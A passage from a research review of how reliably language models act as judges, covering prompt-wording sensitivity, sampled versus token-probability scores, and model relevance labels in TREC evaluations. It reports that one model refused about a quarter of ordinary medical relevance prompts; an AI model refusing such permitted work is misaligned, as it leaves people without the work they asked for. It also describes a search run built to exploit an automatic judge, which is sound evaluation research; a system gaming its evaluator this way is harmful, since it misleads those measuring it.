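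*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern on knowledge questions with typos, swapped words and shuffled options. It measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero if the answer never changes. With swapped words, Gemma 7B's entropy was 0.53 for first-token choices and 0.32 for written answers. Mistral 7B's was 0.25 for first-token choices and 0.27 for written answers, so its written answers were no more stable. Mistral's first-token choice differed from its written answer on only 10% of the questions, against 57% for Gemma. The benefit of written answers therefore seems to come largely from cases where the first token isn't the answer.

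The same check is possible for the safety models. In the three Qwen models, U and S together averaged at least 99.8% of the first-token probability, so likelihood scoring wasn't misreading answers that began in another way. These models' scores still had average standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.27. The objection is stronger for Llama 3.2, whose two labels had only 59% of the probability on HoliSafe-Bench, and for MiniCPM, whose labels had 68% to 73%.

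### When the provider hides the probabilities

Token probabilities are often unavailable for the strongest models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them starting with Gemini 3.0 Pro. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return only five, and only in some configurations.

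*Auditing the Judge* (2026) calls a judge's single yes or no a "one-bit degradation" of the probabilities behind it. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines the scores of language-model judges, the average rank correlation rose from 0.263 with written scores alone to 0.367 when the method also used scores computed from token probabilities.

One substitute is to ask the same question many times at a temperature above zero and count the answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) averaged 30 answers per question at temperature 1, because only seven of its 25 models returned token probabilities. If the true probability of yes is 0.75, the share of yes answers among 30 has a standard error of 0.08. That may be precise enough for applying a threshold, but it is too coarse to rank documents near the top. A document with a probability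 of 0.98 would get 30 yes answers about 55% of the time, and would then tie with one at 0.999.

Sampling several answers has an advantage for models that reason before answering, because it averages over different chains of reasoning, while a token probability reflects only one. But repeating one prompt can't show how rewording it would change the answer.

### Varying the prompt instead of repeating it

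Using a different wording for each query addresses both problems. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested this on 2,780 health and life science articles, which one researcher had graded for quality on a four-point scale. The models graded the articles from their titles and abstracts, using 58 similar prompts. For most prompts that asked for whole-number grades, Gemma 3 27B changed its grade no more than about 5% of the time when given the same prompt again, so repetition added little information.

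In nearly every set of prompts, ten answers to varied wordings agreed better with the human grades than ten answers to a single wording did on average. In most sets, the varied wordings also did better than the best single wording. The comparison is fair because the number of queries was the same.

The gains looked larger for five other models:

| Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Average of all 58 |
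|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.322 | 0.448 | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 0.185 | 0.257 | 0.417 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.027 | 0.403 | 0.446 |
| Magistral | 0.013 | 0.206 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.210 | 0.326 | 0.433 |

These are rank correlations with the researcher's grades. They compare a single query with each prompt to an average of 58 queries, so some of the gain could come from the number of queries rather than the variety of wording. GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities support this explanation. With its best prompt, a score weighted by those probabilities reached 0.517 from one query, almost as high as the average of all 58.

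Copying a wording that worked well with another model is risky, because the prompts that gave Gemma 3 the highest correlations tended to give GPT-4.1-mini the lowest. Averaging over several wordings avoids having to know which one suits the model, but it takes more model calls.

### Asking the model to write a number

A cheaper option is to ask the model to state a probability or confidence score in its reply. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o-mini estimate the chance that each of 96,800 journal articles belonged to each of four quality grades. More than half the replies gave the same four percentages, 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%. When GPT-4o-mini graded the same articles directly, over 90% of its grades were 3, although that list gave grade 3 only a 40% chance. Scores based on the written percentages agreed less well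 with the quality indicator than ordinary grades did, and grades weighted by token probability agreed best.

Hsiao reports better results with newer models. The models answered true or false about the quality or factual accuracy of a text and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The best prompt warned them that they had been overconfident in the past and told them to argue for both answers before deciding. On summary criteria where human raters often disagreed, the written scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 held up better than scores from their token probabilities. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the token probabilities did better.

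That comparison varied how subjective the task was, but not how the prompt phrased it. Hsiao's other results suggest that the confidence a model writes also depends on wording. Adding only the short warning about overconfidence reduced the average calibration error on factual accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for the older models and 3.6 for the newer ones.

The choice of scale has a similar effect. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the range of numbers that judges could use, then converted all the scores to a common scale. One shifted range lowered the average by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that, with three open models, more reasoning reduced the effect of changing the scale only slightly on average. For Qwen3.8 27B, changing the range moved 19.1% of texts to a different category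 at the lowest reasoning level and 22.0% at the highest.

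## Two 2026 tests of judges against their own repeat answers

A judge can give different answers to the same prompt. Temperatures above zero make answers partly random, and even at zero, tiny rounding differences between runs can change a borderline answer. Some of the disagreement between two wordings may therefore come from this variation rather than the wording. To measure how much, researchers also have to send the judge identical prompts and count how often its answers match.

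In the toy example, the new wording adds 0.5 to every document's log-odds. A judge that always gives its likelier answer changes 14% of its answers between the two wordings and none between two runs of the same wording. If the judge samples its answers at temperature 1, two runs disagree on about 37% of the documents when the wording changes and about 36% when it doesn't. A researcher who compared only the two wordings would attribute the disagreement to the rewording, although almost all of it is random.

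### Twenty-five judges and four tasks

The current version of *JudgeSense* measures how often a judge repeats its answer to an identical prompt and subtracts that rate from its agreement across wordings. It covers 880 items and 25 judges, accessed through six providers. The researchers wrote five instructions for each of four tasks, used two of the five for each item, and sent each prompt twice. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave a summary the same coherence rating 79.2% of the time across wordings and 99.8% of the time on identical prompts, so the effect of rewording was −0.206.

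Suppose a judge gives answer k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. The expected agreement across wordings is Σ p_k q_k, while two runs of the same wording agree with probability Σ p_k² or Σ q_k². Subtracting the average of those two repeat figures gives:

effect = −½ Σ_k (p_k − q_k)²

The expected effect is zero if both wordings produce exactly the same probabilities and negative otherwise, so almost any rewording will have some effect. The researchers treat effects smaller than 0.02 as unimportant in practice, a threshold they chose after seeing the first judge's results.

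Random variation in a judge's answers makes it look less sensitive to wording on this measure. In the toy example, the effect is −0.14 with fixed answers and about −0.01 with sampled ones, although the rewording shifts the log-odds by the same amount. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that wording doesn't matter if the judge often gives different answers to identical prompts. All but one of the judges ran at temperature zero, yet their repeat agreement ranged from 63% to 100% across judges and tasks. The researchers excluded 11 of the 98 judge–task combinations from their main analysis because repeat agreement was below 90%.

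| Task | Possible answers | Judges counted | Average effect | Judges with effects within 0.02 of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | −0.181 | 0 |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | 24 | −0.057 | 4 |
| Pick the better of two replies | A or B | 20 | −0.045 | 6 |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | −0.034 | 9 |

Several judges came from the same companies, so their results were not fully independent. After allowing for this, the researchers could show that the average effect was larger than 0.02 for coherence and for true statements, but not for the two A-or-B tasks.

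The five-point scale explains part of the instability in the coherence ratings. Most changes on the full scale were by one point. When the researchers merged 4 and 5 into "high" and 1 to 3 into "low", the average effect shrank from −0.181 to −0.074. That was still the largest effect among the four tasks, although a different cutoff might have given a different result.

The judges' coherence ratings also matched human ratings poorly. The most accurate judge matched the human rating 45% of the time, compared with 35% for always answering 4. A model that can barely distinguish a summary that deserves a 3 from one that deserves a 4 may switch between those ratings after a small change in the prompt.

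### What a choice between two passages can show

The relevance task uses 250 pairs of passages for 50 queries about COVID-19, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers matched the passages in each pair on how well their words fitted the query. A rule that picks the passage with more query words was right only 54% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best judge, was right 90% of the time.

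If a new wording makes the model more lenient towards both passages by the same amount, its choice between them stays the same. The small effect of −0.034 is therefore compatible with large changes in the share of yes answers when the same model judges one passage at a time. The task about true statements is closer in format to yes/no relevance judgments because it requires a yes or no about a single text, but truth and relevance are different criteria.

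The five relevance instructions are also very similar. One asks which passage is more relevant, and another tells the judge to "pick the passage with higher relevance". None of them defines relevance, so the results don't show what happens when a team rewrites a long set of grade definitions. Nobody independently checked that the instructions in each pair mean the same thing, although the full list gives little reason to doubt it.

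Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the relevance prompts, perhaps because of their medical content, while Haiku 4.5 refused none. Sonnet also gave unreadable answers 33% of the time with one wording in each pair and 12% with the other. *JudgeSense* counts an unreadable answer as a disagreement but drops refusals because they aren't judgments. Sonnet's repeat agreement on this task was only 79%, so it isn't among the 24 judges in the table.

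### Newer judges, larger judges and a change of software

The judges include recent models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, but none from OpenAI. Of the 16 judges with usable results on every task, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the smallest average effect and Llama 4 Scout the largest. Gemini's effect may be understated. On coherence, it gave the same answer to identical prompts only 90.2% of the time, barely above the cutoff, and that much noise pulls the measured effect towards zero.

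Larger models were not reliably steadier. On the relevance task, the effect was −0.032 for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, −0.004 with 14 billion and −0.036 with 32 billion. On coherence, the effect differed greatly between judges, at −0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.062 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The researchers also ran Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that runs a model as an agent. The harness handled items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. The table shows how often Haiku gave the same answer.

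| Task | Direct: reworded | Direct: identical | Harness: reworded | Harness: identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 79% | 100% | 56% | 68% |
| True statements | 96% | 100% | 90% | 91% |
| Better reply | 90% | 97% | 87% | 88% |
| More relevant passage | 93% | 99% | 80% | 83% |

After subtracting the variation between answers to identical prompts, Haiku seems less sensitive to wording under the harness, with the effect on coherence shrinking from −0.206 to −0.124. Without that subtraction, it would seem much more sensitive. But Haiku's answers were less repeatable under the harness, which leaves less room for a measurable effect. A stability figure from direct calls may therefore be wrong for a judge run inside other software.

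### When yes meant no

The researchers withdrew results from an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because of one badly designed instruction. Four of the five instructions about facts asked whether a response was correct, but the fifth asked, "Does this response contain factual errors?", which reversed the meaning of yes. A judge that found a response accurate would answer yes to the four and no to the fifth, and the benchmark counted this as a contradiction.

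Five instructions make ten pairs, and four of those pairs include the reversed question. If a benchmark uses all ten pairs equally, a perfectly consistent judge will seem to contradict itself on 40% of the items. In the earlier results, eight of nine judges had an apparent contradiction rate of about 37%. The researchers recognised that the reversed question was at fault because it would be strange for unrelated models to be equally unstable.

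Mistral-7B seemed to be the most consistent of the nine judges, with a rate of 29%. After correction for the reversal, the other eight agreed with themselves every time, and Mistral did so only 88% of the time. It had probably missed the reversal on some items and answered both questions with the same word, which the benchmark counted as consistency.

The same mistake could easily occur in a relevance experiment that mixes "Is this passage relevant?" with "Is this passage off topic?" Converting the answers to a common meaning removes the false contradictions, but the questions still differ in difficulty because the judge has to keep track of what "yes" means. The current version of *JudgeSense* avoids the problem by using the same answers, with the same meanings, for every instruction in a task.

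The earlier results had another flaw. All nine judges picked passage A in every relevance pair, which gave them perfect consistency scores. The researchers suspected that the judges preferred whichever passage came first, or that the better passage usually came first. The current version shows each pair in both orders, and the median judge picks A 52% of the time, which suggests that the old items were the main cause.

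The earlier coherence figures have also not held up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same rating across wordings 99.2% of the time in the earlier version, but no judge exceeds 89.2% in the current version. The current version also contradicts an earlier claim that the newest models are the least consistent.

### Upwork's 825 conditions

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, an October 2026 study from the freelancing platform Upwork, reports much larger losses of agreement. It tests five models on 33 dataset-question pairs, each with five prompt wordings, for a total of 825 conditions. The questions concern dialogues, answers and summaries, not the relevance of search results. The models are GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-30B. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of each original prompt, and human reviewers checked that the task stayed the same.

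The study's main measure is Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two sets of labels. The models ran at a temperature very close to zero except where the table shows otherwise.

| What the study compared | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Five runs of the same prompt | 0.89 |
| Five runs of the same prompt at temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |
| People given reworded instructions | 0.80 |
| Models given reworded prompts, according to the text | 0.24 |
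| Models given reworded prompts, according to the main table | 0.40 |

The two averages for reworded prompts don't match, and the researchers don't explain why. In the main table, the average for each type of question lies between 0.26 and 0.69, so no weighting of these types can produce 0.24. Questions about summary quality, which are missing from that table, might explain part of the gap. Both averages are far below the 0.89 for identical prompts, so rewording changed many labels at this temperature.

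Raising the temperature to 0.7 lowered agreement about as much as rewording did, if the main table is right. A team that tested two wordings at 0.7 might find a kappa near 0.4 and blame the wording, when running one wording twice would have given nearly the same result.

For the human comparison, ten freelancers rated 650 items under the same rewordings, with at least three people per item. This comparison is less secure because the researchers describe the human figures as "normalized to 0–1" without explaining how. Kappa normally ranges from −1 to 1. If they rescaled that whole range, a reported 0.80 would equal an ordinary kappa of 0.60, which is still higher than the models' average, but by much less.

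Some of the rewordings also changed the criteria. The original prompt for rating replies from 1 to 10 lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One variant mentions accuracy, completeness and whether the answer addresses the question, and another mentions clarity, usefulness and fit with the context. A clear but inaccurate reply could reasonably get different scores under these prompts. This group had an average kappa of only 0.28. Some of the variation may come from different definitions of the task, as with the 72 independently written relevance prompts.

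The judges' consistency depended heavily on the type of question. Average kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer was supported by evidence, but 0.26 for whether a dialogue reply was good. Kappa also varied widely within a single model. For gpt-oss-120B, it was 0.85 for whether an answer was correct and 0.15 for whether a reply was interesting.

The researchers also checked a newer model, GPT-5.1, by comparing it with GPT-4o on 400 examples. Kappa between the two models was 0.82 on objective tasks, 0.68 on dialogue and 0.25 on summaries. The researchers conclude that both models have the same instability, but the comparison can't show how much rewording affects GPT-5.1, because GPT-5.1 could give identical answers under all five wordings and still disagree with GPT-4o.

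### Why yes/no answers looked both stable and unstable

The study's results on yes/no questions seem contradictory. Across wordings, raw agreement was higher for yes/no questions than for those with a longer scale (0.32 versus 0.14), but Fleiss' kappa was lower (0.21 versus 0.28). Yet the original prompt's answer matched the majority answer of the five wordings in 94.7% of the yes/no cases.

A high match with the majority is possible even when kappa is zero. Suppose a judge answers yes to a random 90% of the items under each of two wordings. Both answers are yes for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both are no for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the wordings agree on 82%. Chance predicts exactly that much agreement:

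kappa = (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0

The agreement is high only because "yes" answers are common. The two wordings produce "no" answers on the same items no more often than would happen by chance.

Comparing one prompt with the majority of five makes the result look even better, because that prompt contributes one of the votes. If five wordings each produced yes at random for 95% of the items, the original prompt would match the majority 95% of the time, but kappa would still be zero. With five coin flips, the first would match the majority 69% of the time. Five yes/no votes also always produce a majority, but votes on a longer scale may not. In the study, 41% of the cases on longer scales had no answer shared by more than half of the wordings, and the original prompt matched a majority answer in only 44.0% of cases.

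The researchers advise against making extra calls with reworded yes/no prompts because the original prompt's answer matches the majority answer so often. That advice could be bad for relevance judgments, where most answers are no. If a judge said yes to a random 100 of 1,000 documents under each of two wordings, its answers would agree on about 820 documents. But only about ten documents would get a yes both times, even though the share of yes answers would be identical.

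The 94.7% is still hard to reconcile with the raw agreement of 0.32. Five yes/no answers form ten pairs, and at least four of those pairs always agree, so 0.32 can't be the average over pairs. It is more likely the share of items on which all five wordings gave the same answer. If so, at least one wording went against the majority on the other 68% of items. If the original prompt had gone against the majority as often as the other wordings did, it would have matched the majority on at most 86% of items. Either the rewordings caused most of the disagreement, or the two figures come from different data.

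The lower kappa for yes/no questions may also come from what they asked rather than from the format. Most were matters of taste, such as whether a reply was interesting, while some of the scales measured correctness or support from evidence. *JudgeSense* used yes/no questions about facts, and half of its statements were true, which keeps chance agreement near 50%. Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself across wordings on 95.6% of those items, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.91. So a yes/no judge can be very consistent even after correcting for chance agreement, at least when the question has a clear answer.

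### Different winners from different wordings

Many people use a judge to compare models, so *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* also tests whether rewording the prompt changes how the judge ranks them. One judge scored answers from four models (GPT-4o, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus) with each of five wordings. Each ranking used 100 examples per task, and the researchers averaged the stability results over three such samples.

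Kendall's τ measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| What the judge scored | Average τ | Rewordings that changed the top model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |
| Replies to Topical-Chat conversations | 0.83 | 1 of 4 |
| Dialogue with assigned personas | 0.80 | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | 0.64 | 2 of 4 |
| Correctness of answers (SQuAD v2) | 0.18 | 3 of 4 |

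A τ of 0.18 means about 41% of model pairs swapped order from one wording to another. On that task, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth.

Model rankings were least stable on correctness, although individual correctness labels were among the more stable. Rankings on everyday dialogue were perfectly stable, although its 1-to-10 scores had one of the lowest kappas. This can happen because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, while a few changed labels can reverse the order of two models that are almost equally good. The researchers don't report the gaps between the models' average scores, so close scores on SQuAD may explain much of the reversal.

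The rankings also have no reported repeat baseline. Identical prompts produced matching labels about 90% of the time, and with 100 examples the mismatches could be enough to swap the ranks of two models with similar scores. Some of the reversals might therefore have happened without any rewording.

### Voting over paraphrases

Combining several wordings reduces the influence of any one of them. The Upwork researchers compared several ways to combine wordings on three datasets with human scores. The table shows each method's correlation with those scores, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

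| Dataset | Original prompt | Average of five | Shared answer only | Shared answer, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

A "shared answer" is one that more than half of the wordings produced. The researchers recommend this method because it has the highest correlations. But it gives no result when no answer has a majority, so its score appears to cover only the easier cases. In the last column, the average fills those gaps. This combined method beats plain averaging only on Upheld, so averaging is the better choice on the other two datasets if every item needs a score.

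Choosing the best single wording would have helped much less than averaging, raising the correlation by at most 0.02 over the original prompt. So the wordings agreed about equally well with people but often disagreed with each other on individual items, as one would expect if they made different errors. Averaging can cancel some of those errors.

Using all five wordings takes five times as many calls as using one. To reduce the number, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict whether the original prompt's answer would match the majority, and planned to use more wordings only when it predicted a mismatch. They estimate that this would take an average of 1.99 calls per item, about 60% fewer than with all five wordings.

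That estimate is probably too low for graded questions. It assumes that the classifier accepts 69% of all items after a single call, but that is its success rate on stable items alone. On longer scales, the original prompt failed to match a majority in 56% of cases, and the classifier flags 85% of such items for further calls. Combining these figures gives about 3.0 calls per item, a 40% reduction. The classifier would also miss 15% of the unstable items, which would keep their original labels.

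The study doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from varied wording. The researchers didn't compare voting over five paraphrases with asking the same prompt five times at a higher temperature, which uses the same number of calls. They acknowledge that repeated judging alone may explain part of the gain. In the earlier test on research articles, however, ten varied prompts usually did better than ten repeats of one prompt, so varied wording may improve results more than extra calls alone. The researchers also didn't test debate between models. Averaging probabilities, as in the safety experiment, would preserve more information than counting written answers.

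## What shifted labels do to the ranking of search systems

A judge that says yes too often can still put search systems in the right order. Suppose system A returns 5 relevant passages in its top ten and system B returns 4. The judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.2 for both systems. On average it counts:

A: 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2 = 5.5

B: 4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.2 = 4.8

Both counts are too high, but A stays ahead. The gap shrinks from 1 passage to 0.7, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. In the toy example of 1,000 documents, a gap of one passage would shrink to 0.82 with the original wording and to 0.69 with the more lenient wording.

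Random errors can more easily reverse a smaller gap. If every query had these counts and the judge's errors were independent, B would come out ahead in about 7% of tests with ten queries and 0.1% of tests with 50.

Adding queries doesn't correct errors that favour one system. Suppose the judge labels 40% of B's non-relevant passages relevant, but still only 20% of A's. B's count becomes 4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.4 = 6.0, which puts it ahead of A. Any rate above 32% would do the same. B's false lead would be about 1.5 standard errors with 27 queries, which most researchers would dismiss as noise, but about 5 with 301 queries, which would look conclusive.

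Errors could be uneven like this if A's bad results are plainly off topic while B's are on topic or repeat the query's words, which can lead a judge to label them relevant. B might also rank its results with a language model that makes the same mistakes as the judge.

### How well model labels reproduce human rankings

TREC calls one system's set of ranked lists a run. To test a judge, researchers score all the runs with human labels and again with the judge's labels, then compare the two rankings using Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, the share of run pairs in opposite order is (1 − τ) / 2, so a τ of 0.90 means 5% of the pairs are in opposite order.

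Even labels from two groups of people don't produce identical rankings of systems. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite a τ of 0.90 between rankings from two sets of human labels whose kappa was only 0.52. Assessors can therefore disagree about many documents, and their labels will still rank systems in nearly the same order. Thomas and colleagues cite a τ of 0.94 for another collection, with 33 runs.

Model labels came close to this early on. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to relabel the results of TREC's 2021 deep learning track and obtained a τ of 0.86. They still advised against giving up human assessment, because the models might have unknown biases and would be judging the output of other models.

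Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 110 runs from TREC-Robust. They used the best of their 32 templates to relabel every TREC-judged document that appeared in the top 100 of at least one run.

| Measure | What it rewards | τ over 110 runs | τ over 250 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| P@10 | Relevant documents in the first ten | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| RBP | Relevant documents, with most weight on the first few ranks | 0.86 | 0.44 |
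| MAP | Relevant documents near the top, over the first 100 ranks | 0.77 | 0.42 |

(The paper's text gives the 0.86 for P@10, but its table gives it for RBP.) The same three runs came out on top under every measure. This judge was stricter than the assessors on the 3,000-pair sample and UMBRELA is more lenient, but both reproduce human rankings fairly well, as the worked example predicts for errors that affect all systems about equally.

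The last column shows how well GPT-4's labels sorted the queries from hardest to easiest. More than a quarter of the query pairs swapped order. Many label errors cancel in a run's score because it averages over 250 queries, but a single query's score depends on far fewer labels.

The effect on system rankings also depends on the evaluation measure. Fernandes and Pereira summarise earlier work on Brazilian Portuguese collections, where model labels ranked systems much as human labels did under NDCG but not under P@10. NDCG can use all the grades, while P@10 requires a cutoff between relevant and non-relevant, so the difference could have arisen because the model placed that cutoff differently from the human judges. But in the Microsoft experiment, model and human labels produced similar rankings under P@10, so the problem doesn't always occur.

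All of these results come from a single prompt wording per judge. Microsoft compared its 42 paraphrases only on individual labels. In the Upwork study, rewording the prompt sometimes changed the top-ranked model, but the study ranked language models by their answers, not search systems.

### The dispute over TREC's 2024 track

The boldest claim for model labels came from the 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation. Upadhyay and colleagues compared four ways of labelling the results of 77 runs from 19 teams. In the first, NIST's assessors labelled passages in the traditional way. In the second, UMBRELA did all the labelling. In the third, UMBRELA chose which passages the assessors saw, and in the fourth, the assessors corrected UMBRELA's labels.

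Rankings from UMBRELA alone closely matched those from the assessors, both on NDCG and on recall, the share of all relevant passages that a run finds. Adding people to the process didn't bring the rankings any closer to the fully manual ones. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring the quality of whole runs. That would save considerable work, since a typical track needs six contractors for two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* by Soboroff, one of Upadhyay's co-authors on the study.

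Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, replied within weeks, using the track's data. The overall τ was 0.89, but they point out that very weak systems inflate this figure, because any reasonable set of labels puts them last. They removed these systems and then looked only at the best ones by the assessors' ranking. They also simulated every team using UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results before submitting them.

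| Systems compared | τ, runs as submitted | τ, all runs reordered by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 of 75 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Among the top 20 runs as submitted, the two sets of labels ordered roughly one pair in four differently. This matters because researchers usually want to show that a new method beats the best existing ones.

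The drop is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, though, because good systems tend to have similar scores, so any noise in the labels will swap more of them. Clarke and Dietz don't report how well two groups of human assessors would agree on the top 20, and without that baseline it's hard to say how much of the drop is due to the model. They also acknowledge that some of the differences could be noise, since assessors judged only 27 queries.

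### A run built to please the judge

Clarke and Dietz give stronger evidence from uwc1, a run that Clarke's team designed to exploit automatic labels. The team pooled the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, then used GPT-4o to grade them and to compare the best ones in pairs. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under the assessors' labels. The team's grading prompt wasn't UMBRELA's, so a team can exploit an automatic judge without using its exact wording.

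For a second run, the same team reordered the track's baseline run using a language model's relevance grades. This moved it from seventh place to third under UMBRELA's labels and from ninth to fourth under the assessors' labels, so ranking with a judge can improve search results by human assessment as well as by the judge's.

In the simulation, reordering the runs with UMBRELA's labels consistently improved their scores under human labels. However, twelve of the reordered runs scored above 0.95 on NDCG, close to perfect, under UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels.

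Given 100 passages, 20 of them relevant, the judge from the worked example accepts 18 relevant passages and 16 non-relevant ones. A system that fills its top ten at random from those 34 will have 5.3 relevant passages on average, compared with 2 if it picked at random from all 100. The results are much better, but the judge labels all ten as relevant. Every non-relevant passage in that top ten is one the judge wrongly accepted, so the false positive rate there is 100%.

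The low correlations in the simulation are weaker evidence than the inflated scores. The twelve best runs scored within 0.04 of each other under human labels, so even the order from the assessors' labels may be partly due to chance. A τ of −0.40 among five systems means seven of the ten pairs changed order.

Clarke and Dietz argue that a relevance judge and a ranking method are the same kind of thing, since both predict how relevant a passage is. On this view, high agreement with people shows that a judge would make a good ranker, but doesn't make its labels a standard for measuring other rankers. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates this with a joke. If evaluators defined the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, the word-matching method, BM25 would be a perfect search engine.

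The same article describes how a team could miss the problem. Researchers validate a judge on systems that don't use it. Developers then add the judge's signal to their systems because it helps. The earlier validation no longer applies to the systems on the leaderboard, but nothing on the leaderboard shows that the systems have changed.

That argument is persuasive for systems that use the same judge or a close relative. It is weaker for comparisons between systems that don't use language models to rank results. It also doesn't rule out using model labels alongside a smaller set of human ones. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) propose tests and guardrails for combining the two. Their co-authors include Clarke, and also Nick Craswell, who worked on the original 2024 study. Dietz has also released Auto-Judge, a collection of human judgments and software for checking judges for circularity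 and other weaknesses.

### When a difference looks significant

Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found similar problems in five years of TREC's deep learning track. They ranked each year's runs twice, once using the queries that people had labelled and once using a separate set that GPT-4 had labelled. With NDCG, τ between the two rankings was 0.80 to 0.90. A version of τ that penalises mistakes near the top more heavily was lower every year, at 0.77 to 0.85, and some runs moved more than 40 places.

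They also tested whether the two sets of labels agree on which differences between systems are statistically significant. Among pairs of runs with no significant difference under human labels, 54% to 94% had one under GPT-4's labels. This is partly because GPT-4 had labelled many more queries, and smaller differences can be statistically significant in a larger sample. With equal numbers of queries, the share fell to between 36% and 67%.

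Otero and colleagues call these cases false positives, but that's too strong. A pair without a significant difference under human labels may still differ, because there may have been too few human-labelled queries to show it. The two sets of labels also covered entirely different queries. Two sets of human-labelled queries would sometimes disagree about significance too, and the experiment doesn't measure how often. Still, the result shows why a small p-value shouldn't be read as proof of a real improvement. A judge can label hundreds of queries cheaply, and in the worked example, having that many labels made B's false lead look conclusive.

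### The 2025 track

A year later, the track's organisers, Upadhyay and colleagues, repeated the comparison, this time combining labels from several models. They compared these with NIST's labels for 22 queries and 46 runs, and again concluded that model labels are a reliable substitute for ranking whole runs, with more disagreement on individual queries.

They don't discuss the top systems separately, but in their published NDCG@30 scores, both sets of labels put the same 20 runs in the top 20, and the same two runs came first and second.

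| Runs compared, by human ranking | Pairs in opposite order | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 18 of 189 | 0.81 |
| Top 12 | 11 of 66 | 0.67 |
| Top 10 | 11 of 45 | 0.51 |

(The calculation leaves out one pair in the top 20 that was tied under both sets of labels.) The 0.81 is much higher than the 0.51 that Clarke and Dietz found for the top 20 in 2024. But 2025 had only 46 runs, compared with 75 in 2024, so its top 12 is a fairer match for the 2024 top 20. Agreement was still higher in 2025 on that comparison. The combined judge may be better than GPT-4o alone, but the queries, the grading scale and the systems also changed, so we can't tell from these figures why agreement rose.

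Agreement still fell among the very best runs. The run that the assessors ranked fourth was eighth under the model labels, and the run they ranked ninth was fifth. Many of these runs had nearly equal scores. Under the human labels, the scores of the fourth and ninth runs differed by only 0.013.

The 2025 data also allow a small test of whether a judge favours search systems that use a related model. The organisers' baseline run reordered results with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and one of the judges was a Qwen3 model of the same size. The run came seventh under both sets of labels. That shows no sign of a large advantage, but one run and one judge among several are too little to settle the question.

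### Yes/no, graded and pairwise labels compared

If extra yes answers ruined system rankings, yes/no labels should rank systems less accurately than grades do. In their 2025 benchmark of judgment methods, Arabzadeh and Clarke had GPT-4o judge passages from three TREC collections in several formats. They ranked every submitted run with each set of labels and compared these rankings with the official one, which is based on NDCG@10 and human grades.

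Pairwise choices don't produce grades, so Arabzadeh and Clarke used "compatibility", a measure that works for every format. It compares a run with the best possible ordering under a given set of labels and puts most weight on the top ranks. The first row of the table shows compatibility computed with the human labels. Those values are below 1 because compatibility and NDCG@10 are different measures, so they roughly indicate the best result a judge could be expected to reach.

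| Labels | τ, 2019 | τ, 2020 | τ, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4o, graded (UMBRELA) | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| GPT-4o, pairwise | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |

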